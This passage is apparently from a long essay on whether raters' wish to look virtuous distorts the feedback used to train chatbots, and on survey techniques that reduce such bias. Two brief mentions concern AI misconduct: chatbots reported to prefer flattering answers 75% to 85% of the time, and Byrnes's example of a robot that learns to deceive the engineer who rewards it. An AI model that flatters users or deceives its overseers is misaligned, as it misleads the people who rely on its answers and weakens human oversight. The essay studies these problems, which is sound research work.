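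Public writing isn't always respectable, though. People using pseudonyms may write things they would never say to a colleague, and partisans may compete to be the harshest. Pretraining probably teaches a model many ways of performing for an audience, and later training makes some of them more common. This might be why only the chat version of Llama 3.1 preferred inaction, even though the pretrained version learned from the same public text.

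Developers' rules are another possible cause. Guidelines affected which images raters flagged as harmful in Wang and colleagues' study, so a rule to avoid offense could make a chatbot timid even if no rater cared how she looked. An outsider couldn't tell from the finished chatbot whether the raters had been following rules or worrying about how they looked. The rules may also reflect the developer's concern for its own reputation, since a company that fears headlines about its chatbot helping a sexist manager has good reason to write strict guidelines. Promising the raters anonymity wouldn't change the effect of that concern on the training data.

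### When an AI does the rating

In AI feedback, a model chooses between answers in place of a human rater. The model has no peers to impress, but it learned from people who did, and its chat training may have exaggerated their habits. The chatbots that chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time would pass on a much stronger preference for flattery than the people who chose them half the time. If human ratings contain moral signaling, a chatbot trained on them could pass it on to the next model in the same way.

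AI raters may also share one another's mistakes. When human raters want to impress different audiences, their errors can partly cancel out. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested made almost the same choices, so asking several of them might add little. But the three models that Kotte tested made opposite errors on offensive tweets, so a developer's choice of AI rater could determine whether a new chatbot becomes too lenient or too strict.

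Some developers give the AI rater a list of written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The model might compare two answers and pick the one that better fits a rule about honesty. The list would reflect its writers' views, including any they adopted because the public would read it. If the writers consult the public, as OpenAI did for its Model Spec, the participants' signaling could also influence the list. Critics can at least read a principle and object to it, whereas nobody can tell from a rater's recorded choice whether she was worried about her image. But a short principle leaves many cases open, and the AI rater will decide those using whatever it learned earlier.

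Written rules can also have too much influence. In some of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, a rule required someone's approval, and following it would harm a person who wasn't there. Thinking about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B toward following the rule, while Llama 3.1 shifted toward contacting the person who could give approval. Signaling isn't needed to explain these shifts, since developers train models to follow instructions. But if a company wrote a principle mainly because it sounded good, a chatbot might follow it even where the company would privately make an exception.

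### An experiment that could isolate signaling

To find out whether raters' signaling affects a chatbot, researchers would have to vary who raters think will see their choices and keep everything else the same. They could ask raters to compare pairs of answers to moral questions, and tell a random half of the raters that a panel would see their choices next to their names. The other half would get a believable guarantee that nobody could trace their choices. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set of choices, starting from the same pretrained model, and use each reward model to train a chatbot.

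If the two chatbots differed by more than chance, the audience would have to be the cause. Some of the difference might come from people thinking harder when others can see their choices, so the researchers would also need to measure how carefully each group read the answers. None of the studies above included this experiment, and perhaps nobody has run it. Even a well-run version would miss any concern for reputation that raters still feel when alone, because that concern would affect both chatbots equally.

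## Whether the public answer or the private one is the better target

Suppose that experiment showed that a chatbot trained by anonymous raters was blunter than one trained by named raters. The developer would still have to decide which to release. Premise 5, that signaling leads away from what an AI should learn, supports releasing the blunter one. But people often behave better in public than in private, so it isn't obvious that a chatbot should copy their private answers.

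"Private" can also mean either what a rater would choose if nobody could find out or what she would choose after thinking hard about all the facts. A man might hide his dislike of immigrants at work, admit it to his wife, and give it up after a month of examining his reasons. His public answer then agrees with his considered one, and the answer he gave his wife differs from both.

### Values beneath the display

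In 2021 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, described a fear about AI systems that succeed in learning human morality. He thought many alignment researchers imagine that people suspect their own ideas of right and wrong are confused and want to find out the truth. He thought this was true of few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. He preferred the account in Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, in which people earn status by displaying virtue, and each group has its own rules about what counts as virtue.

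Storr points out that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because living donors usually give to a relative or friend. His historical examples are stronger. Readers of *The Guardian* voted the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes Woman of the Millennium, but she was also a eugenicist who wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. An AI that had learned the respectable opinions of her time might have helped her.

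Dai worries that AI could also keep such opinions from changing. People who ask an AI to make them more moral may partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. The best argument for private values builds on this:

1. Much of what people profess is whatever their group rewards.
2. Groups have often rewarded cruelty.
3. A capable AI that learned people's professed morality would help them act on it and protect it from doubt.
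4. People have other, kinder values that depend less on what their group rewards.
5. AI should therefore learn those values instead.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, came closest to defending the fourth step in her reply to Dai. She thinks that people's real values are largely genetic and hardly change, and that moral reasoning and status games only determine which values they pretend to have. In her view, the real values include some concern for other people's happiness, though each person cares far more about some people than about others. She also suspects that people exaggerate how much they care about what happens far away from them.

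Such exaggeration could do a lot of harm. Suppose ten people in a town of 100 want to live openly as gay couples, which is worth 20 points to each of them. Each of the other 90 privately minds by 1 point but professes to mind by 5. Going by private values, allowing it gains 200 points and loses 90. Going by professed values, it loses 450, so an AI that added up what people said would forbid it. (Kosoy would have people's interests bargained over, not added up, partly to protect minorities from this kind of majority.)

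Her claim that people have fixed values is the weakest part of her argument. She offered little evidence for it and said she had not yet written up the full case. She would identify a person's values as whichever ones make the person look most like a rational agent. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any values can fit any behavior, given suitable assumptions about the person's mistakes. Even if people have fixed values, those values may not be kind. Dai replied that people's concern for others hasn't stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality.

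Dai said he did not know what his own values were or should be. He hoped for AI that would encourage people to reflect or make them better at philosophy, and did not conclude that AI should learn private preferences. His argument against freezing today's public morality applies equally to freezing today's private wishes. But reflection can also involve seeking status. Kosoy pointed out that moral philosophers play a status game too, in a tribe that awards status differently, and Dai agreed.

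### Ideals that people fail to live up to

Kazeev and Phan (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They think people show their better selves in what they say they want and their flaws in what they reward in the moment. For example, people say they want AI to be honest but then prefer the answer that agrees with them.

UNICEF figures they cite show a similar gap. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because UNICEF also counts shouting and insults as violent discipline. Still, an AI would probably be gentler if it learned from what parents say rather than from what they do.

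Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. AI that meets these requirements could adapt to local values. They want developers to test each requirement against something other than people's approval. For instance, they would judge medical advice by patients' health and a model's honesty by whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.

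Kazeev and Phan's evidence shows why they need such outside tests. Fewer than half of the people surveyed in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. In many countries, most people openly reject homosexuality. Kazeev and Phan are therefore defending particular ideals, and they defend public opinion only where it agrees with those ideals.

Kazeev and Phan's floor may also permit things they want it to forbid. They say it would keep an AI from endorsing domestic violence, but more than 130 jurisdictions still allow parents to hit their children at home. An AI could endorse hitting children there without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan could reply that this advice would be incompetent because it harms children's development. But they also say the user's goal determines what counts as competent advice, and some parents mainly want obedience.

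Flattery and moral signaling can push ratings in opposite directions, so a developer who trained a chatbot to flatter people less might also make it more prim.

Speaking in public might also improve people's values, not just hide the bad ones. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) examines an argument for this that Elster drew from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a factory owner wants a tariff on foreign steel. He can't defend it to parliament by saying it would make him rich, so he talks about jobs. After years of doing this, he may start to care about jobs. Elster later called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

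Elster also distinguished shoppers from citizens. A shopper can please herself, because her choice mostly affects her. A citizen chooses for others too, and they can object if her reasons are spiteful or selfish. Raters are more like citizens in this respect, since strangers will live with the chatbot they help to train. Together these points make a good case for the public answer:

1. People often fall short of standards they sincerely accept.
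2. Having to justify a choice to others discourages reasons that only the speaker could accept.
3. A chatbot affects many people besides its raters, so its behavior should rest on reasons those people could accept.
4. AI should therefore learn the answers that people are prepared to defend in public.

Elster liked this view of politics but raised several objections to it. The factory owner can sincerely adopt whichever economic theory makes his tariff look good for everyone. People in groups may also reinforce one another's mistakes. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if everyone had agreed, because unanimity may come from conformity. He adds that selfish errors may partly cancel out, whereas the errors of a group are all in the same direction. Similarly, a bias that most raters share does not cancel out when a reward model is trained on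 their ratings.

A bigger problem for AI training is that raters don't usually argue with anyone. In parliament, an opponent can point out that the tariff would make cars more expensive. A rater works alone, and even if she has to write a sentence explaining her choice, nobody answers it. She may feel the pressure of an audience without hearing objections that could improve her judgment.

### Is virtue signaling so bad?

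The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people should stop treating virtue signaling as a vice. In *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?*, he notes that critics have used the term against climate activists and vegetarians, among others. He has argued that one proper function of moral talk is to show commitment to moral norms. Moral talk also gives listeners evidence, because they have reason to suspect that something is wrong if many sensible people condemn it.

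This evidence is good only if people judge reasonably independently of one another. In Kuran's example of ten employees who all dislike a company policy, the silence of nine of them is no evidence that the policy is good. Likewise, if 1,000 raters condemn an answer because each expects the others to, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is bad.

Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, reply that virtue signaling helps public discussion only insofar as it is a case of a broader practice they call norm signaling. For example, a woman can tell her neighbors that she supports a rule against loud parties without wanting them to admire her for it. Observers seem to make a similar distinction. According to *Virtue Discounting*, people can think well of someone who does good in public if they believe she is promoting a norm, but they give her less credit if she seems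 to want a better reputation.

Norm signaling is close to the norm-setting that developers may want from raters. Levy's defense is therefore a good reason to preserve the influence of a rater's wish to uphold a rule, but a poor reason to preserve the influence of her wish to look better than other raters. Unfortunately, either wish can lead her to give the same rating.

### Would any morality remain without approval?

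People's wish for approval might be a source of their values, as well as a reason to hide or restrain them. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, proposes this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He thinks the brain rewards people when somebody they like pays attention to them and seems pleased, and that imagining such a reaction can also trigger the reward. For example, a man alone in his kitchen can feel good because his best friend would admire what he is doing. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

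One of his examples is a person saving to buy a car in three months. The car is a distant reward, but the saver can feel proud today, perhaps while telling friends about the plan or imagining telling them.

Byrnes distinguishes this from simply wanting to be seen. If an engineer pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, he would expect the robot to learn to get noticed, and to deceive her when that worked. In people, he thinks, the reward also responds to their own thoughts. A person who has a shabby motive can keep it from her friends but not from her own brain, so she comes to want better motives. (The research on self-deception suggests that she can sometimes hide it from herself fairly well.)

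If Byrnes is right, most of the desires people endorse are roughly the ones their friends and heroes would admire. Removing all the influence of approval would remove most of those desires and leave mainly urges such as hunger and fear. So a developer couldn't get a purer morality by removing the signaling from a rater's answer. In the earlier formula v + λs, approval would have shaped both the private value v and the pull of appearances, λs.

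The details are speculative, since Byrnes attributes the reward to hypothetical groups of brain cells. But others have reached similar views about approval. Discussing his 2018 study in an article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer described pride as an internal reward that draws people toward acts that make others value them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and have helped pass on norms.

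In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a sympathy reward, separate from the reward for approval, that makes people want their friends and heroes to be happy. A nurse who doesn't care about approval could still want a patient's pain to stop. But he thinks the same brain circuit can also make people enjoy seeing their enemies suffer, so a morality built on sympathy alone might be more sincere than one built on approval but no fairer.

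It also matters whose approval a rater wants. On Byrnes's account, she gets her morals from people she admires. She may not admire the data company, but still choose cautious answers because it could stop sending her work. His argument is a good reason to keep her internalized concern for reputation, but not the extra caution she shows only because the company records her clicks.

People can also approve of poor substitutes for doing good. Skeptic's *The Good Side of Virtue Signaling* defends signaling as a normal part of social life, but compares easy outrage to junk food because it satisfies people's craving to show that they care with much less effort than helping anyone. Clicking on a rating form is one of the easiest ways to express outrage.

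### Standards in place of preferences

Raters often contradict themselves on similar items, so they may not have a settled answer for an AI to learn. Elster gives another reason for doubt: people's wishes often depend on what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If someone asked him in private whether he wanted grapes, he would sincerely say no, but he might still be better off with them.

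*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target altogether. They leave out much of what people mean by their values, and some values may be impossible to rank on a common scale. The standard theory of rational choice also provides no criterion for which preferences are morally acceptable. The paper concludes that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

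A customer doesn't need to know what his pharmacist privately thinks of people who take sleeping pills, as long as she checks the dose and keeps his prescription confidential. Similarly, a standard for chatbots might require them to tell the manager in the hiring example that his plan is illegal and unfair, but not to lecture him.

The people who negotiate the standards will still have audiences. A union's delegate might vote for a rule she thinks is silly because her members expect it. Elster points out that discussion has to end, and if people still disagree, they have to vote. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with bad values could write those values into the agreement. But unlike most raters, negotiators know what they are deciding and can answer one another.

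The right standard may also depend on how much power the AI has. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, suggest that a personal assistant affecting only its owner could reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but that a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on any one person's whims.

### Does a signaling origin discredit a judgment?

A critic might say that if people condemn something because condemning it makes them look good, nobody should take their condemnation seriously. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Dale and Saad explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, and one species is in fact native there. But you no longer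 have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that people's values are unjustified because evolution shaped them, and evolution favors whatever helps survival and reproduction, whether or not it is morally true. Global versions apply this to all of morality, so they threaten public and private answers equally and can't help anyone choose between them. Local versions target particular values, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals.

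People may condemn plagiarism because doing so earns them trust, but they probably earn that trust partly because plagiarists take credit that belongs to someone else. If plagiarism hurt nobody, condemning it would likely impress fewer people. A local argument from signaling is therefore often doubtful when it claims that what earns trust has nothing to do with whether the condemned act is wrong.

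A signaling origin is a better reason to doubt how harshly people condemn an act than to doubt that it is wrong, since the people in Simpson and colleagues' study trusted a judge who was harsher on the plagiarist than they were. If DeScioli is right that moral rules mainly help bystanders take the same side, some of the rules are also suspect, because many different rules could serve that purpose.

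Private preferences can have equally suspect origins. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for egoism but not the case for impartial concern for everyone's good. If they are right, a critic who dismisses a rater's public concern for strangers should be even more suspicious of her private wish to keep her money. Elster notes that desires can be morally admirable even when people acquire them by conforming.

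Debunking also fails where people's attitudes determine what is correct. Dale and Saad give the example of etiquette. Showing that table manners came from a wish to impress dinner guests doesn't debunk them, because the rules are just whatever people accept. The same may be true of a chatbot's tone. If most people consider a phrase rude, it is rude, even if they only picked up that reaction to fit in.

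Some philosophers think morality also depends on people's attitudes, but Dale and Saad point out that moral judgments could still be mistaken. Suppose the moral truth is whatever people would accept after reflecting on all the facts. A woman who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief once she learned why she holds it. If she would, she was mistaken all along. A rater could similarly ask herself whether she would still prefer the proper answer after realizing that she chose it to look good.

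Dale and Saad are cautious about letting AI systems revise their values in response to such arguments. They think it is safer for a powerful AI to change too little than too much, because a bad change could make a safe system dangerous. They doubt that feedback from ordinary people would teach an AI to handle these arguments well, and prefer to train it to ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all agreed. This assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, and they acknowledge that it sometimes isn't, as when a car is moving at highway speed.

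### Four cases

Premise 5 isn't true of every question, so developers who removed every effect of an audience from their data would improve some answers and make others worse.

In the hiring example, suppose that 60% of raters choose the answer that objects to the manager's plan, but a quarter of them do so only for the record, so 45% would choose it in private. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training at τ = 0.1 makes the chatbot object about 98% of the time with the public data and about 12% with the private data. The public answer is better here because the women the manager plans to reject could accept the reasons behind it, but have no reason to accept the prejudice behind his plan. Private ratings might still help in judging tone, if many raters who favor an objection dislike the scolding that comes with it.

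Choosing between the public and private answers about hiring is harder where the public ideal and common practice are far apart. Kazeev and Phan report that about nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through personal connections. This measures how widespread people think the practice is, not whether they approve of it. A young woman in Beirut may hate the system and still ask a chatbot to help her write to an uncle at the ministry. Refusing would uphold the ideal but put her at a disadvantage to applicants who still used their connections.

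Audiences disagree more about eating meat than about sex discrimination. A rater might condemn it to fit in with animal activists, or make fun of vegetarians to fit in with ranchers. Levy mentions that the author Bjørn Lomborg has called vegetarianism virtue signaling. But pigs on farms would suffer just as much even if every vegetarian were showing off. What a rater eats also reveals little about her values, since she may think needless cruelty is wrong and eat bacon anyway.

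Her stated principle is a better starting point than her habits, but it doesn't settle how much a pig's pain matters or whether people need meat. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that people tend to value humans above other animals because of tribalism, which would cast doubt on most people's public and private answers. Counting raters' answers, named or anonymous, can't resolve this. A chatbot could explain the main arguments to a user who asks whether eating meat is wrong, and give a recipe to a user who asks how to make beef stew.

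The private answer is often better for frank medical advice. Suppose a man with advanced cancer asks how long people with his diagnosis usually live. One answer gives the median survival time and explains that half of patients live longer. Another says that every patient is different and he should stay positive. A rater might choose the vague answer to avoid looking cold, although she would want the figures if she were ill. Her choice goes against both her private wish and the honesty that most people say they want from AI.

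Kazeev and Phan would rule out comforting falsehoods even when they help. Exaggerating a treatment's chances might persuade some patients to stick with it, but a doctor can choose what to emphasize and when to say it without making anything up. Some patients would rather not know, so the chatbot could first ask the man whether he wants to. What he wants to hear about his illness should count for more than a rater's concern for how they look.

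An audience can easily make people less fair by pushing them toward harsher punishments. Suppose five neighbors discuss a teenager who stole a phone charger, and each privately thinks he should do 10 hours of community service. The first proposes 10 hours, and each of the others proposes 5 more than the previous speaker to avoid seeming soft. The fifth proposes 30 hours, and the average proposal is 20, twice what any of them thinks is right. A chatbot that learned from the discussion would recommend punishments that are too severe.

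Privacy doesn't always make people milder, though. The store owner might privately want to beat the boy up, but say in public only that he should get a fair hearing. A developer should use the neighbors' private views to set the number of hours, and the store owner's public view to include the right to a hearing.

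## Ways of asking that could reduce the distortion

A developer who wants the neighbors' private views on the teenager's punishment can't get them by asking everyone in the same room. Survey researchers have had this problem for decades, because people also give less than truthful answers about drugs, taxes and voting. Researchers can sometimes look up whether a person voted, but there is no record of what a rater privately thinks of a chatbot's answer.

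*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives four conditions that must all hold for a sensitive topic to distort a person's answer: she has some person or group in mind, she thinks they can work out her answer at least roughly, she thinks she knows which answer they want, and she expects a different answer to harm her, for example through embarrassment or lost money. A developer can therefore remove the distortion by breaking any one of these conditions. Guaranteeing payment whatever raters choose weakens the fourth. Hiding a rater's answers from other people breaks the second, but not when the person she has in mind is herself.

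In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) recommend matching the remedy to a person's motive for distorting their answer. Strong anonymity suits people who fear punishment, and disguised answers suit people who worry about their reputation. People protecting their self-image may need a gentler question or one about somebody else.

### What survey researchers have tried

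*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments from 2017 to 2021 on reducing social desirability bias among Western adults. The table shows its results for eight methods.

| Method | How it works | Experiments | Clearly reduced bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| List experiment | People say how many statements they agree with, but not which | 29 | 15 |
| Randomized response and related methods | Chance disguises each answer | 19 | 8 |
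| Face-saving wording | The question makes an awkward answer easier to give | 18 | 18 |
| Different survey mode | For example, a web form replaces an interviewer | 16 | 8 |
| Asking about others | People say what a typical person thinks or does | 13 | 6 |
| Appeal to honesty | People promise to answer truthfully | 5 | 4 |
| More anonymity | Fewer people can see or trace the answers | 4 | 0 |
| Fake lie detector | People believe a machine will catch them lying | 3 | 1 |

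"Reduced bias" usually means that more people gave the embarrassing answer, which doesn't prove that their answers were true. The figure for randomized response also includes eight experiments that one team designed to show when the method fails. The method worked in 8 of the other 11.

None of these experiments involved ratings of chatbot answers. Researchers have tried a few other designs on AI systems or on data for training them, including veils of ignorance, public deliberation and training for raters. They have studied some other designs only mathematically.

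### Promising anonymity

Anonymity has a disappointing record in the table, even though it is the obvious remedy for deliberate misreports. Zaal and colleagues count none of the four experiments as a success, though elsewhere in the review they list one of the papers as finding a reduction. One likely reason is that people who fill in web surveys already assume they are anonymous, so promising it changes little.

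Some people may also doubt the promise of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned out to reveal personal information, and that a ZIP code, gender and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. A rater who has just given her age and background has some reason to be suspicious.

Anonymity can also make people careless. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) note in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that anonymous respondents admit to more unflattering attitudes and behavior, but that researchers have too readily taken this as a sign of honesty. According to the British Psychological Society, they warned that students who complete questionnaires as a course requirement may treat anonymity as permission to make little effort. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison might do the same, and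 a developer couldn't withhold payment for careless work without knowing who did it.

### Disguising each answer with chance

Randomized response protects people even if the company keeps every record. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* describes the original version, in which a person secretly throws a die to decide whether she responds to "I have used cocaine" or "I have never used cocaine". When she says "true", the interviewer doesn't know which statement she is responding to.

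For chatbot answers, a rater could secretly draw one of four cards before each comparison. Three of the cards tell her to pick the answer she prefers, and the fourth tells her to pick the other one. Each label is then the reverse of her real preference with probability 0.25. If a share π of raters really prefer the candid answer, the expected share of recorded choices in its favor is

0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

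If 55% of the recorded choices favor the candid answer, the estimate of π is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.5, or 60%. Without this correction, the estimated reward gap would be 0.20 instead of 0.41.

The disguise makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error. An estimate from 1,000 ordinary choices would usually fall within 3 percentage points of the truth, while one from 1,000 disguised choices would usually fall within 6. To get back to 3, the developer would need about four times as many disguised choices, or 4,000.

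Computer scientists have adapted this method to RLHF. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), each label stays the same with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and is flipped otherwise, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A flip rate of 0.25 corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, so seeing a label can change the odds of any guess about the rater's choice by at most a factor of three. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) calculates the minimum error this kind of privacy must add to the learned rewards, and gives a method that adds at most a constant multiple of that minimum.

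Raters who make many comparisons get much less protection. Out of 100 disguised choices, about 75 would be recorded as favoring the decorous answer if the rater always prefers it, and about 25 if she always prefers the candid one, so the company could easily tell the two raters apart. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that protecting a rater's whole record with randomized response makes the error grow with the square root of the number of labels she gives.

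These papers are about protecting raters' privacy, and a proof can't show that protected raters will be more candid. A rater also has to trust the software if it flips her labels after she clicks.

### When people don't follow the cards

The evidence from surveys is mixed. *Physical and cognitive doping in university students using the unrelated question model* cites an older meta-analysis of 38 validation studies, which concluded that randomized response gives more valid answers than conventional methods. But the results of those studies varied widely, and most of them used interviews or paper forms.

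Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, ran a stricter test online. They had 6,152 people play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus, then asked whether they had reported their result honestly. In one game, players secretly predicted a die roll and then said whether they had been right. Since only a sixth should have been right, the researchers estimated that about 25% of players cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it. Neither of two standard versions of randomized response clearly did better than asking directly.

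A newer version, the crosswise model, asks people whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. It looked more successful, with nearly 30% of cheaters admitting they had cheated, but about 11% of honest players also said they had, presumably because they had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. In the second game, where the researchers could see each die roll, only about 5% of players cheated, and the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. Overall, none of the indirect methods classified people more accurately than a direct question.

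If more confessions were the only test, the crosswise model would have been judged a success. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the model with a study designed to separate honest answers from random ones, so the dispute continues.

Moral ratings could make people especially reluctant to follow the cards. In the experiments designed to make randomized response fail, people ignored the instructions when obeying would make them look guilty of something they hadn't done. In one of Höglinger and Jann's conditions, so many people apparently refused to give an incriminating answer that the estimated cheating rate was negative. A rater who sincerely objects to the sexist manager's plan might likewise refuse when a card tells her to pick the neutral answer.

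### Counting statements

In a list experiment, raters say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 raters into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee most days". The second group sees the same four, plus "I would rather a chatbot answer legal questions about hiring without moral comments". If the first group counts 2.1 true statements on average and the second 2.5, about 40% of raters agree with the added statement. If only 25% agree when asked directly, some are probably hiding their view.

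This method also loses precision. If counts typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people, so the 15-point gap would be barely detectable. The method also fails to hide the answers of a rater who agrees with all five statements. Because it doesn't otherwise reveal individual views, a developer can use it to check a few important questions but not to label thousands of pairs.

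Blair and colleagues compared list experiments from more than 30 years with direct questions on the same topics. The bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and for prejudice it was close to zero. This is some evidence against premise 2, since people would seem to have strong reasons to hide prejudice. But a 10-point bias on an evenly split pair of answers corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, which training can turn into a near-certain choice.

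Web forms may already remove some of the bias. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found that a list experiment, which hides each person's individual answer, lowered reported turnout in a national telephone survey but made no significant difference in eight internet surveys. Raters also work online, without an interviewer.

### Pretending to detect lies

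In the bogus pipeline, researchers convince people that a machine can tell when they are lying. This gives people a reason to admit the truth, because getting caught in a lie would be more embarrassing than the truth itself. Zaal and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers taped sensors to participants' cheeks and wrists, said the sensors detected muscle movements linked to deception, and staged a test to convince participants that the machine worked.

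In 1993, Neal Roese and David Jamieson combined 31 published studies of the method and concluded that it reduces socially desirable answers. But of the three recent experiments in Zaal and colleagues' review, one succeeded and two had mixed results.

If a company told raters that software detects insincerity from their mouse movements, it would be lying to workers who depend on it for pay. The lie would work only until they found out, and after that they might not believe honest promises of anonymity either. It would do nothing about self-deception, because a rater who believes her own answer has no reason to fear a lie detector. A rater who has internalized a concern for her reputation might even become more cautious, because she would think of the software as another observer.

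### Gentler and less direct questions

Face-saving wording has the best record in the table. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, researchers asked people whether they had met friends or gone shopping. Some participants first read that many people had changed their behavior while others had continued their activities, and they could answer "only when necessary" as well as yes or no. This group was more likely to admit breaking the rules. But the 18 successful experiments come from only four papers, and one paper contributed 12 of them.

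A developer could easily do something similar. The hiring comparison might begin, "Some people want a chatbot to object to a plan like this, and others want it to just answer the question." This could help a rater who feels that a decent person would always choose the objection, so it might reduce distortion from internalized concerns and self-deception, which anonymity doesn't address. It also works for every comparison and requires no extra data. But raters may take the sentence as a hint that the developer wants fewer objections. Survey researchers have the same problem, since people who met friends just for fun may accept the excuse that it was necessary.

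Asking raters what other people would prefer is less promising. The method relies on raters attributing their own private views to others, and Zaal and colleagues found no version of the question that worked consistently. It could easily backfire, because raters in Wang and colleagues' study thought other people would find images more harmful than they themselves did, so asking them about others would have produced more cautious ratings.

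Raters who have no view need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". A "no preference" button would let a rater skip a comparison instead of picking whichever answer is easier to defend. Some raters would also use it to avoid admitting an awkward preference. If raters pressed it much more often for moral questions than for equally close comparisons of recipes, that would be a sign of discomfort.

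### Choices and real stakes

People may also communicate their values better by making choices than by describing them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Participants later made 13 similar choices. An AI predicted 74% of these later choices correctly after seeing the earlier ones, 71% after reading the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were as useful for prediction as the written instructions, if they came from the more difficult or revealing questions.

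The gap seems to arise because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions based on the same person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Participants weren't trying to look good, and choosing lotteries isn't a moral question. The experiment therefore supports the general practice of collecting comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparisons are less vulnerable to signaling than statements, and raters give up nothing by making either.

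Raters might report their preferences more accurately if they had to live with the results. A developer could use each rater's choices to shape an assistant that the rater then uses for a month. If she rewards moral comments she privately dislikes, she will have to read them whenever she asks for help with a letter to her landlord. The annoyance might even outweigh an internalized wish to choose the proper answer. However, personal assistants for many raters would be expensive, and the method suits questions about tone and frankness better than questions about what is owed to strangers, where a rater may have a stake in the wrong answer, as she would if she wanted help cheating on her taxes.

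### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another way to reward honesty, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions the method as a possible tool for RLHF.

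Suppose 40% of raters choose the candid answer about the gambling brother and 60% choose the decorous one, but every rater predicted a split of 25% to 75%. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share (strictly, the geometric mean of the predictions):

- candid: ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47
- decorous: ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, with a perfect prediction scoring 0. Here everyone gets 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60), or about −0.05. If both parts count equally, raters who chose the candid answer score 0.42 and the others score −0.28. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than raters predicted.

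Honesty improves a person's expected score because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately prefers the candid answer will usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than other people do, so she should expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that in a large group, if everyone else is honest, a person maximizes her expected score by being honest too.

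Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, published in 2012. They promised some of them donations to charity that depended on how truthful their answers were. The true rate of data falsification is unknown, but 1.7% of the psychologists with this incentive admitted to it, compared with 0.6% of the others.

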